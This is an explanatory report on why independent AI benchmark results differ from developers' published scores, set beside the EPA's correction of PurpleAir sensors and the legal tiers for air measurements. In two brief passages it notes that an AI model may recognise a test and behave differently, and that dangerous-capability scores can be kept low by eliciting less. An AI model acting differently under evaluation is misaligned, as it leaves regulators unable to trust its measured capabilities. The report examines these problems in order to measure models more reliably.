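# When independent AI risk evaluations disagree with official results

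## Who measures AI risk, and how often the results differ

An AI evaluation is a test, under set conditions, of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Developers evaluate their own systems before release and publish the scores. Government institutes, universities, companies, non-profits and crowds of users also run tests. Regulators have begun to use the results. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) points to Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which uses benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring) to identify models that carry systemic risk. Sometimes two parties test what looks like the same thing and get different numbers. A regulator, customer or journalist then has to work out what the difference means.

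### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

A well-known case began in December 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said o3 had solved a little over 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved under 2%, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, ran the test itself. Epoch published its result of about 10% on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

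The two parties had tested different things, partly because the model had changed. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a set of reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI, had tested both the December system and the released one. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the public o3 was a different model from the December "o3-preview" and that OpenAI had tuned it for chat and product use. On the first version of ARC-AGI, the preview scored 76% and 88% at two levels of computing power, while the released model scored 41% and 53% at its low and medium settings.

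Test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering, had changed too. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, had linked the 25% to aggressive test-time compute settings, according to Dataconomy's *A o3 da OpenAI reivindicou 25, o teste independente diz tente 10* (2025). OpenAI told ARC Prize that the public o3 did not come with that much compute. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the questions also differed, because OpenAI's result was based on the 180 problems in the November 2024 version, while Epoch used 290. Epoch adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps.

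OpenAI's o3 announcement contained two scores, one of at most 10% and another of at least 25%, according to a comment from Epoch's side under the post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch's result roughly matched the lower score, which had not made the headlines. Epoch did not know whether the higher score came from extreme computing power, tools, a majority vote over many attempts, or some mix of these. People outside OpenAI can only guess how much of the 15-point gap each cause explains, because nobody published a run that changed one thing at a time.

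Both scores are now out of date. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting a score of 97.6% for its GPT-6 Astra model on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). Epoch also changed the test in June 2026, correcting 135 of the original 350 problems and removing 12 more (42% in total), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

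### The parties, and what "official" means

The developer builds the system and can test any version of it, including with settings unavailable to customers. A government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, tests on behalf of the state. An independent evaluator, which may be an academic group, a company, a non-profit or a crowd, neither builds nor regulates the system. An outside party also carries out a commissioned evaluation, but the developer pays for the test or controls it by contract.

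Some evaluations are more independent of developers than others, and Epoch AI's work varies in this respect. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50. OpenAI receives the questions for those 50 without the answers, so they are not a held-out test in the strict sense, which requires that the developer has never seen the questions. Epoch may publish results for any model, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch's FrontierMath run on Grok 4 was a commissioned evaluation because the model's developer, xAI, paid for it, though Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full control over publication.

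An official result is a measurement that a regulator relies on by default. It may come from a developer with a legal duty to report or from a government body, and the difference matters. Official status determines whose result a regulator believes first, but it doesn't change the error in the measurement. OpenAI's 25% was launch publicity, not an official result. If a law had required OpenAI to report the score, it would have become official, but it would still have been produced with the same unusual amount of computing power.

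Developers' figures can also change for reasons that outsiders struggle to follow. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. The hallucination rate, or how often the model makes things up, was first listed as 4.2%, then as 2% when OpenAI republished the page, and later as 4.2% again. OpenAI said most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that its fixes gave the best estimate of the available model's performance. A disclaimer on the page read, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort."

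Developers and outside evaluators also measure different things. Reuel and colleagues searched 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties, for tests of social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. Developers' reporting was sparse and in some areas declining, while outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more broadly and more rigorously. But only developers can report with authority on where their training data came from or what their infrastructure costs, so a regulator that relied on either group alone would miss whole subjects.

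### Target quantity, random error and bias

Judging which party is right requires knowing each one's target quantity, which is what it was trying to measure, including the version of the system and the conditions of use. For example, "the share of these 290 problems that the o3 released in April 2025 solves with this scaffold and this computing budget" is specific enough, while "how good o3 is at mathematics" is too vague.

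Suppose a model would correctly answer 40% of a large pool of questions, and an evaluator estimates that share from random samples of 100 questions. The first sample gives 43%, the second 36%, and the third 41%. This scatter is random error, and its typical size, called the standard error, is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. Quadrupling the number of questions in each sample would halve it.

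Now suppose the grading software rejects one correct answer in ten because it misreads the formatting. The scores then scatter around 36% instead of 40%. The four-point difference is bias, which is error that shifts results in one direction and does not shrink as more questions are added.

To find the bias, the evaluator needs a reference measurement with a known and accepted error to check other measurements against. Here, an expert might mark a few hundred answers by hand. That would expose the faulty grader, and dividing later scores by 0.9 would correct them, much as the US regulator's formula corrects readings from cheap PurpleAir air sensors. The correction works only while the grader keeps marking one correct answer in ten as wrong, and a new model that formats its answers differently could change that rate.

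FrontierMath is a real example of bias. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's announcement, the corrections of June 2026 raised all scores and left the rankings broadly similar. The faulty problems had been lowering every model's score, and rerunning the old test would never have revealed this.

### Four sources of disagreement

Sometimes the parties have tested different systems under the same name, as with o3 and its preview. Results for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, also depend on which company hosts the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes hosts that cut answers short. It also reports that requests sent to Amazon's Bedrock service through an intermediary lost the setting for how hard the model should think, so OpenAI's gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels.

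Results reported under the same benchmark name can also come from different sets of questions. FrontierMath has had several versions. OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 programming tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark because of infrastructure problems.

Scores on the same test can differ greatly depending on how it is run. Epoch reports that changing only the scaffold shifts SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. According to Forlini, ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 63% on its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, with the standard harness (another word for scaffold) and at 99.9% with a more powerful one. Elicitation means using prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out what a model can do. Any low score may mean that the evaluator did too little of it.

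The last source of disagreement is how results are scored. When ARC Prize ran the released version of o3 at its high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks, and 82% of those were right. If the missing answers are counted as wrong, the score falls to about 30%. The 82% figure overstates the model's performance because the tasks it answered tended to be the easier ones, while the 30% figure includes a penalty for timeouts. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard.

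In practice, these sources overlap. OpenAI raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, on its own version of the hacking test ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%. It then told Forlini that it was looking into returning to 5.5%, because the higher score came from a reasoning level not on sale for Sol. Both scores could be accurate, since they measure different things. A customer choosing between products wants the lower one, while a regulator worried about what the model could do inside the company or if stolen should want the higher one.

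### How often the results differ

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest count, covering 101,955 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks as of June 2026. Most of these results could not be compared across organisations, because 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of one model with one benchmark had a single reporting party. In 181 cases, different organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark by the same metric. Their scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range in 94 of those cases (51.9%), which means more than five points on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

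The paper also gives a rate of 7.2%, which is based on a different unit. It is the share of model-benchmark pairs with several reporting parties in which any metric diverged, or roughly 65 of about 900 pairs. But the 181 comparable groups can belong to at most 181 of these pairs. The survey had no scores from different organisations to compare for the other 700 or so, and the 7.2% rate counts those pairs as free of disagreement. The figure of 94 of 181 is therefore a better measure of how often organisations differ when they measure the same thing.

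That figure is also uncertain, because the threshold ignores sampling error. If a model that answers 70% of questions correctly is tested on two separate random sets of 198 questions, its scores will differ by more than five points over a quarter of the time by chance alone. With 10,000 questions in each set, a four-point gap would almost certainly be real but would fall below the threshold.

The survey also relied on software to match model and benchmark names across sources. In hand-checked samples, the software matched 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks, and when it wrongly merges two benchmarks, it can create a false disagreement. Ambiguous model names can do the same. "Llama 3.2" scored 20.9% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro in one organisation's report and 61.8% in another's, but Llama 3.2 is a family of Meta models of very different sizes, so the two organisations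 may well have tested different ones. Because of these problems, the survey can't support an estimate more precise than "roughly half".

Readers usually cannot find out what caused a disagreement. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting that a second party would need to repeat the test. For 180 pairs with reports from both sides, third parties had provided an average of 16.6% of those settings, and developers had provided none.

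### Eight developers on GPQA

A smaller comparison was much more favourable to developers. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its published score on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions, with the score from Epoch's own runs. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's result that the company had endorsed.

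| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
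| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

The last column gives the result of a z-test, which expresses a gap in units of standard error. For Llama 4 Maverick, the gap is 69.8 − 67.0 = 2.8 points and the standard error is also 2.8, so z is 1. If Meta's figure were another draw from the distribution around Epoch's score, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 32% of the time. By convention, a result is statistically significant when that chance is below 5%, which requires a z beyond 1.96. None of the eight results is close to that threshold, and Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

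However, the test could not have caught a modest exaggeration. Meta could have reported a score five points above Epoch's 67% and still passed, because the cut-off for that row is about 5.5 points. Both sides also used the same 198 questions, so the part of the standard error that comes from the choice of questions affects both scores alike. Comparing answers question by question would be more precise. Six of the seven developers that published their own figure reported a higher score than Epoch did, and the average excess across all seven is 1.1 points. Gross inflation on GPQA looks unlikely, but the excess could easily be chance or a slight bias too small for this method to detect.

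These results don't justify the same confidence in other tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that works only within a certain range. When every task is too easy or too hard for a model, the score no longer distinguishes it from models of similar ability. Three of the models above already score between 84% and 88%. GPQA is also simple to run, since the model reads a question and picks one of four lettered options. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to be significant with 198 questions.

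In agentic tests, a model works through many steps with tools. These tests add a scaffold, a software environment, and limits on time and tokens, each of which can change the score. Outsiders also check these tests least. In the *Evaluation Cards* survey, developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Official and independent estimates may therefore differ on the size of a capability gap, as they did for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.

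A developer benefits from a high score on GPQA, so it has every reason to elicit the model's best work. On tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon, a low score is more convenient, and the developer can get one by trying less hard to elicit what the model can do.

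## Cheap air sensors and the correction the US regulator built

Air-pollution agencies have dealt with conflicting measurements for longer than AI regulators have. Thousands of people and community groups in the United States own a small particle sensor made by PurpleAir, and its raw readings are usually much higher than those of nearby government monitors. Scientists at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measured the difference and built a model to correct for it, and the agency put the corrected readings on a public map. Some of the government monitors also turned out to read too high.

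### How the two instruments work

Both instruments estimate PM2.5, the mass of particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres across, in micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³). Short-term and long-term exposure to these particles are both associated with higher mortality.

Agencies take the reference measurement by drawing air through a filter for 24 hours and weighing the filter before and after. Georgia's environmental regulator, Georgia EPD (2026), calls this Federal Reference Method the "gold standard". A filter gives only one value per day, which is little use to someone deciding whether to go outside this afternoon, so agencies also run continuous monitors that EPA has approved as equivalent to the filter. Some of these infer mass from how much beta radiation the collected particles absorb, and others from how much light the particles scatter. The official results here come from filters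 and approved monitors run by state, local and tribal agencies.

A PurpleAir sensor costs $230 to $260 and weighs very little. A fan pulls air past a red laser, a detector at right angles to the beam picks up the light that particles scatter, and software converts that light into an estimate of particle mass. The conversion depends on assumptions about the particles, because small ones scatter more light per microgram than large ones. Plantower, which makes the laser units inside the sensor, calibrates them on outdoor air from several Chinese cities. If particles in Iowa scatter more light per microgram than the ones used for calibration, the sensor will read high there.

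Humidity adds to the problem because particles take up water in damp air and scatter more light, while the official monitors are designed to measure dry mass. Approved optical monitors control humidity with a dryer or heater, but a PurpleAir relies only on the slight warmth of its electronics.

Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements (2021), in *Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data*, found that raw PurpleAir readings were about 40% too high in most parts of the country. The three EPA scientists did not work out how much of this error came from the factory calibration and how much from water. They didn't need to, since a correction model only requires that the error vary predictably with something the sensor measures.

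### Building the set of paired readings

The method relies on collocation, which means running a cheap instrument beside a reference instrument so that both measure the same air. Barkjohn and colleagues searched for public PurpleAir sensors listed within 50 metres of an official monitor. Owners enter these locations themselves, and they may have moved house, taken the sensor indoors or given a false address for privacy. The team therefore asked the local agency whether each sensor was really at the station, and dropped any they could not confirm. Agencies volunteered data from other sensors, and EPA sent out more sensors to cover missing regions and climates.

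This produced 53 candidate sensors at 39 sites in 16 states, with data from September 2017 to January 2020. In many cases technicians had fixed the sensor to the railing of the monitoring shelter, within about three metres of the official inlets, so a difference between the two readings came from the instruments and not from local pollution that reached only one of them.

Iowa had supplied 10,907 pairs of daily averages, or 55% of the total, so a model fitted to all the pairs would mostly have described Iowa's particles and weather. The team cut the state's share to 3,762 pairs, the same number as California's. They kept all the days with high pollution, which matter most for health, and sampled at random from the rest. That left almost 12,000 pairs according to the paper's abstract, though the paper's state-by-state counts add up to 12,635.

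Each PurpleAir contains two laser units, called channels, which take turns sampling the same air. If a spider crawls into one, their readings will differ. The team discarded a daily average when the channels differed by more than 5 µg/m³ and also by more than 61%. Both limits are necessary because readings of 2 and 5 differ by 86% but only by a harmless 3 µg/m³, while readings of 100 and 110 differ by 10 µg/m³ but by less than 10%. The check removed 2.1% of the data, and the team dropped three sensors whose channels still differed widely, leaving 50.

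The channel check needs no reference instrument, so it works on any PurpleAir sensor. It finds broken units but not the 40% error, because both channels have the same design and calibration and are wrong in the same direction.

### Choosing and testing a model

Barkjohn and colleagues compared models by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared daily error, which gives large errors extra weight. They considered only inputs that every PurpleAir sensor reports or that can be calculated from those it reports, because a correction that required a weather station would be useless for a sensor on a remote farm.

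| Inputs to the model | RMSE (µg/m³) |
|---|---|
| Reading only | 2.88 |
| Reading and dew point | 2.86 |
| Reading and temperature | 2.84 |
| Reading and humidity | 2.52 |
| Reading, humidity, temperature, dew point and all their interactions | 2.42 |

Adding humidity to the correction clearly reduces the error, while adding temperature makes little difference. The largest model has the lowest error, but it has 16 fitted numbers, compared with three in the humidity model, and extra numbers let a model follow the quirks of the data it was fitted to.

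The team tested the leading models on data withheld from the fitting to see whether the improvement was real. In one test they fitted each model to 15 states and predicted the sixteenth, repeating this for every state. In another they split the period into 30 blocks of about four weeks and withheld three blocks at a time. A simple linear correction reduced the typical average bias on withheld dates from 4.2 µg/m³ to zero. Adding humidity reduced the average size of the daily errors by a further 0.3 to 0.4 µg/m³. The more complex models did no better on withheld states, and their coefficients shifted depending on which data the team left out. Barkjohn and colleagues chose the humidity model.

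They had fitted it with the PurpleAir reading (PA) as the outcome and the official value as the input, because most of the error lies in the PurpleAir:

PA = s₁ × PM2.5 + s₂ × RH + i

RH is the relative humidity in percent, as the sensor reports it, and s₁, s₂ and i are the fitted numbers. Solving for PM2.5 gives the published correction:

**PM2.5 = 0.524 × PA − 0.0862 × RH + 5.75**

Each extra microgram of real particles adds about 1.9 (1 / 0.524) to the sensor's reading, and ten extra percentage points of humidity add about 1.6.

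The correction cut the RMSE from 8 to 3 µg/m³, where the average concentration was 9 µg/m³. Subtracting a constant would have cut it only to about 7, because the raw readings were about 4 µg/m³ too high on average and √(8² − 4²) ≈ 7. Most of the error varied from day to day, but much of that variation followed concentration and humidity, so the equation could remove it.

Other researchers got similar multipliers from different data. *Wildfire Smoke Adjustment Factors for Low-Cost and Professional PM2.5 Monitors* (Delp and Singer, 2020) reports 0.48 for smoke from the Camp Fire in California. *Field Evaluation of Low-Cost Particulate Matter Sensors for Measuring Wildfire Smoke* (Holder, Mebust and colleagues, 2020) reports 0.51 from EPA's earlier smoke tests, with a similar relationship between sensor and reference from one fire to the next.

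Corrections fitted to a single place were less accurate elsewhere. When Barkjohn and colleagues applied them to the national data, an equation built for wood smoke in one part of Oregon gave values 34% too low on average, and one built for Salt Lake City gave values 51% too high. PurpleAir's map had offered both as options, so two people looking at the same sensor could see very different readings.

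The national equation has weaknesses too. It underestimated winter pollution in Fairbanks, Alaska, and PurpleAir sensors tend to miss the larger particles in dust. Iowa and California still made up more than half of the data, and only three sites were rural. Leenose, Vilagi and colleagues note that regional and nationwide corrections often leave some bias, and that the sensors need to be carefully calibrated for their location.

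### A reading of 60

Suppose a PurpleAir reads 60 µg/m³ at 50% humidity. The correction gives:

0.524 × 60 − 0.0862 × 50 + 5.75 = 31.4 − 4.3 + 5.75 ≈ 33

EPA's air quality index groups concentrations into health categories. "Moderate" ends at about 35 µg/m³, "unhealthy for sensitive groups" runs from there to about 55, and "unhealthy" begins above that. The raw reading falls in "unhealthy" and the corrected one in "moderate", two categories lower.

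But the corrected value is close to a boundary. At 10% humidity, the same reading would become 36, which is "unhealthy for sensitive groups". A later EPA study, *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke* (Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues, 2022), found an RMSE of 9 µg/m³ for hourly values between 28 and 42. A corrected hourly value of 33 is therefore good evidence that the air is not "unhealthy", but it isn't enough to tell which of the two lower categories applies. Daily averages are steadier. In the 2021 study, the corrected sensors gave the right daily category 91% of the time, one category too high 6% of the time and one too low 3%.

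A PurpleAir sensor outputs two estimates of PM2.5, labelled cf_1 and cf_atm. The equation uses cf_1, but PurpleAir's map has shown cf_atm by default for outdoor sensors. The two are identical up to about 25 µg/m³, but above 100, cf_1 is 50% higher. In smoke with a cf_1 of 300 and a cf_atm of 200, at 50% humidity, the equation gives 159 when applied to cf_1 and 106 when mistakenly applied to cf_atm. PurpleAir also had the two labels swapped in its data downloads until late 2019.

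### Extending the correction to heavy smoke

The highest daily average in the 2021 study was 109 µg/m³. In the summer of 2020, western wildfires pushed hourly concentrations in some towns to around 1,500, and the equation badly underestimated them. In very thick smoke, a PurpleAir's reading no longer rises in proportion to the particles in the air, so a straight line fitted at low concentrations gives estimates that are too low.

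Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues needed paired readings from extreme smoke, but few official stations had a PurpleAir sensor attached. They added sensors within roughly three kilometres of a monitor, a looser standard than true collocation. Some of the monitors were portable instruments that agencies had brought in for the fires. EPA had not approved these as equivalent to its reference methods, although they had been accurate in smoke in earlier tests.

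The extended correction in Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues keeps the original equation for cf_1 readings up to about 570 and uses a curve above about 611:

PM2.5 = 0.000421 × PA² + 0.392 × PA + 3.44

Between those readings, it blends the two, steadily giving the curve more weight so that the result doesn't jump. For a reading of 1,000 at 50% humidity, the original equation gives 525 µg/m³ and the curve gives 816.

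The extended correction is less precise than the original was in ordinary air. Twelve of 13 sensors at ordinary sites met EPA's performance targets, compared with five of 15 at smoky sites when judged on hourly averages. Above 600 µg/m³ the RMSE was 216 µg/m³, or 25%. That error is large in absolute terms, but people in smoke that thick don't need to know whether the true figure is 700 or 900.

### Onto the public map, but not into the legal record

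In August 2020, EPA and the US Forest Service added PurpleAir sensor data to their AirNow Fire and Smoke Map, which already showed official monitors, smoke plumes and fires. Evans, Larkin and colleagues (2021) explain in *AirNow Fire and Smoke Map* that the agencies wanted coverage where no permanent monitor existed. They also worried about confusion, because people were already consulting private sensor maps that used different time periods and health indices from the government's. The launch coincided with one of the worst fire seasons in US history, and the map drew over 7.4 million page views in three months. By January 2022 it displayed more than 12,000 PurpleAir sensors.

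According to slides from EPA (2024), software discards hourly data when the channels differ by at least 5 µg/m³ and at least 70%, then averages the channels and applies the correction. If the humidity value is missing or impossible, the software assumes 50%. This adds little error, since even a true humidity of 90% would shift the result by only 3.4 µg/m³. The agencies also exclude sensors that are labelled as indoor, were installed less than 48 hours earlier or show temperatures suggesting they are indoors.

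PurpleAir is no longer the only source of data for the map's sensor layer. EPA's *Technical Approaches for the Sensor Data*, updated in August 2026, lists sensors from the company Clarity as included and networks run by Oregon and Washington as provisional. New networks have to go through a written protocol with requirements for the sensors and their data.

Even when corrected, PurpleAir readings don't count as evidence that an area meets the national PM2.5 standard. Agencies judge that from filters and approved equivalent monitors. Besides accuracy, record-keeping is a reason to keep the two kinds of data apart. At an official station, an operator records what happens at the site and checks the data. Barkjohn and colleagues note that nobody keeps such records for a sensor on a private porch, so some odd readings will never be explained. The map is meant to help people protect themselves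 from smoke, and for that purpose an approximate reading from the next street can be more useful than an excellent one from 50 miles away.

### An approved monitor that also read high

Filters supplied only a fifth of the official values in the 2021 study. The rest came from approved continuous monitors, and Barkjohn and colleagues checked how well these agreed with filters. They had comparisons for 24 monitors. The ratio of monitor to filter readings should have been between 0.9 and 1.1, but for ten monitors it was higher, reaching 1.3 in the worst case. All ten were Teledyne T640s or T640xs, which estimate mass from scattered light, as a PurpleAir does.

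The team kept the T640 data, about 20% of the total, because agencies used the monitors for regulation and dropping them would have made the data less diverse. To test the effect of this choice, it also fitted the correction to filter data alone. That changed the multiplier from 0.524 to 0.492, which would lower the corrected value in the example above from 33 to 31. The flaws in the reference were therefore small compared with the 27-point error that the correction removed. They mattered more in smoke, and the 2022 study excluded all T640 readings above 35 µg/m³.

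The bias was a bigger problem for the official network. EPA (2024), in *Supplemental Information on the EPA's Update of PM2.5 Data*, reports that the T640, approved in 2016, went from about 30 reporting monitors in 2017 to about 400 in 2023. Agencies liked it because it was precise and needed little maintenance, but from early on they reported that it read about 20% higher than filters beside it, and higher still in smoke.

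Teledyne developed a correction from paired T640 and filter data across the country. EPA approved it in April 2023, and monitors began receiving it through a software update that June. In May 2024, EPA applied the correction to all T640 readings in its database back to 2017. *EPA update to soot monitoring data could ease compliance* (Reilly, 2024) called this step unprecedented. EPA kept the raw readings public but marked them as excluded from decisions about the national standard. A state could ask to keep using a site's raw data if it could show that they were more accurate.

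Teledyne at first treated its equations as confidential, and Georgia objected to the use of a secret "black box" in regulation. In its response to public comments, EPA (2024) reported that the company had agreed to release them, but by then the comment period had closed.

Once the equations were public, others could test them. On days at or below 20°C, the correction multiplies readings up to 10 µg/m³ by 0.813 and subtracts 1.861 from anything higher. If a T640 reads 20% high, a filter value of 25 appears as 30. The correction lowers that only to 28.1, whereas multiplying by 0.813 would give 24.4. Georgia EPD compared 68,096 pairs of readings from 217 sites nationwide and found that many corrected monitors still read more than 10% high. With the single multiplier, only a few did. EPA says that the correction brought many more sites within its limits for bias. Both can be true, because a monitor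 whose bias fell from 20% to 9% would be within a 10% limit but still read high.

The size of the bias also depends on which filter the T640 is compared with. EPA runs an audit programme that takes portable filter samplers to monitoring sites, and the T640 looks less biased against those than against the agencies' own filters. If an audit filter gives 10 µg/m³, the agency's filter gives 9.5 and the T640 gives 11.4, the T640 is 14% high by the audit filter and 20% high by the agency's. Georgia EPD accepts that the audit filters have less bias, but argues that monitors should match the agencies' filters anyway. Most of the health studies behind the national standard used those filters, so any bias in them is already built into the limit. The argument is sensible, though Georgia also has an interest in lower readings, which make the standard easier to meet.

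A remaining error of 10% can determine whether an area meets the annual standard, which has been 9 µg/m³ since 2024. An area whose filters average 8.5 would average about 9.4 on a monitor that reads 10% high. In Oregon, agencies had found T640xs reading 20% to 70% above other instruments. The state had to accept the inflated data for Klamath Falls, a town already failing the standard, according to the NR3 Coalition's *Request for Correction under the Information Quality Act* (2026). The coalition represents manufacturers and mining companies, which face higher costs in areas that fail. It asked EPA to stop using T640 data in decisions that impose such costs.

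As of March 2026, EPA's page on the request, *RFC 26002* (2026), listed no reply. Georgia EPD has meanwhile made filter samplers the primary instrument at almost all of its T640 sites. A federal court has given EPA until 6 February 2027 to decide which areas fail the 2024 standard, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026).

### What made correction possible

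The PurpleAir correction worked because five conditions held, at least approximately.

1. Both instruments had one target quantity: the mass of fine particles in the same air, averaged from midnight to midnight. Had one of them measured particles in a kitchen and the other particles outdoors, a formula linking the two would have had little meaning.

2. There was an accepted reference. Filters have errors of their own, and Georgia and EPA's auditors can disagree about which filters to match, but everyone in the dispute agrees that weighing a filter is how to check an optical monitor.

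3. There were paired data from the conditions in which people would use the correction. The original equation passed its tests on withheld states and dates and still failed in the smoke of 2020, because no smoke that thick had been in the data.

4. The error was stable, both over time and from one unit to the next. Barkjohn and colleagues say a single national equation was possible only because PurpleAirs of the same model agree closely with each other. They saw no large deterioration in sensors up to two years old, but could not vouch for older ones. The T640 is more delicate in this respect. At one Georgia site, a T640 at the required humidity setting read 14.6% high, while another beside it at a much drier setting read 15% low. A formula fitted at one setting would be wrong at the other.

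5. The instruments did not react to being tested. A PurpleAir scatters light in the same way beside a government monitor as it does on a porch, whereas an AI model may be able to recognise a test and behave differently. People can still make a test unrepresentative. The agency staff in the 2021 study gave their sensors good airflow and often checked the data regularly, so the sensors may have performed better than those in private hands.

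## What the law lets outside air measurements do

Correcting a cheap sensor's reading can make it more accurate, but the reading has legal effect only if a law provides for it. The EU grades air measurements by accuracy and specifies what each grade may be used for. Louisiana restricts what community groups may do with readings from equipment that EPA has not approved. A US federal programme requires companies to respond when a qualified outsider reports a methane leak, but EPA has suspended the programme and now proposes to abolish it.

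### The EU's tiers

The EU's current air quality directive is the European Parliament and Council's *Ambient air quality and cleaner air for Europe* (2024). It recognises four ways of finding out how polluted the air is:

- Fixed measurements come from instruments that stay in one place for at least a year.
- Indicative measurements meet looser accuracy requirements and may cover only part of the year.
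- Modelling calculates concentrations from data on emissions, weather and terrain.
- Objective estimation is expert analysis, often with the help of statistics.

These are quality tiers, which are based on how evidence was produced and determine what it may be used for. Each tier has a maximum uncertainty. From 2030 the EU's limit for the annual average of PM2.5 will be 10 µg/m³, and near that limit the maximum uncertainties are as follows.

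| Method | Maximum uncertainty, annual PM2.5 | At 10 µg/m³ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed measurement | 30% | ±3.0 |
| Indicative measurement | 40% | ±4.0 |
| Modelling or objective estimation | 1.7 times that of fixed measurement | ±5.1 |

The percentages describe 95% confidence intervals. If an indicative campaign that barely qualifies gives an annual average of 10, the true value is probably between 6 and 14.

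The 2008 directive, which the new one replaces, allowed an uncertainty of 25% for fixed measurements of particles and 50% for indicative ones, according to its annex *Data quality objectives*. In micrograms, both kinds of measurement now have to be more accurate, even though the percentage for fixed measurements has risen. This is because the PM2.5 limit in 2008 was higher, at 25 µg/m³, and 25% of that was more than 6 µg/m³. The gap between the two allowed uncertainties has also narrowed. An indicative measurement could once be twice as uncertain as a fixed one and can now be only a third more uncertain.

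The methods a country may use depend on how polluted its air is. Authorities must use fixed measurements where the annual average exceeds 5 µg/m³, half the limit, and may add the other methods to show how pollution varies between stations. Below that level, modelling, indicative measurements or objective estimation is enough. A country can also cut its required number of fixed stations by up to half if models or indicative measurements fill the gaps well enough.

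Results from the lower tiers can also prompt further measurement. If a model shows pollution above the limit on a street that no fixed station represents, the directive provides for an extra measurement there, either fixed or indicative, lasting at least a year. This is a confirmatory test, a stronger measurement made because the first one raised concern. If a fixed station does represent the street and shows no breach, the country may choose not to report the modelled breach.

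These rules apply regardless of who owns the instrument. A 2024 technical specification from the European standards body CEN sorts particle sensors into three classes. Sensors in the best class are accurate enough for indicative measurement, and those in the second are accurate enough for objective estimation. The third class has no official role but suits education or citizen science. In principle, a community network with good sensors could supply tier-two evidence.

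In practice, a national or regional authority has to adopt the data first. Governments designate the bodies that assess air quality, and the directive gives residents no procedure for submitting a reading and requiring an answer. Residents can go to court instead. In *Craeynest*, a case brought by Brussels residents and an environmental group, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that national courts can review where authorities put their monitoring stations. A cheap sensor that shows high pollution on an unmonitored road can't prove a breach of the limit, but it could help show that the official station is in the wrong place.

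Member states have until 11 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most of it applies from the following day, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2881* (2024). So as of early December, the new tiers are law but have hardly been tried.

### EPA's targets for sensors

EPA has nothing quite like the EU's middle tiers. Everything except filters and approved monitors is "non-regulatory". EPA published a test protocol for these instruments in 2021, with targets that a PM2.5 sensor should meet. The tester runs at least three sensors beside an approved monitor for 30 days, at two sites with different climates, and compares the daily averages.

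| What the test checks | Target |
|---|---|
| Slope (rise in the sensor's reading per microgram of real particles) | 0.65 to 1.35 |
| Intercept (the fitted reading in perfectly clean air) | −5 to 5 µg/m³ |
| R² (share of the variation that the straight line explains) | at least 0.70 |
| RMSE (typical error) | at most 7 µg/m³, or 30% of the average |
| Spread between identical sensors | at most 5 µg/m³, or 30% of the average |

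An uncorrected PurpleAir sensor in the national data set would miss the targets for slope and RMSE, with a slope of about 1.9 and an RMSE of 8 µg/m³. After EPA's correction, the RMSE was 3 µg/m³. The targets are therefore useful for telling which sensors need correcting.

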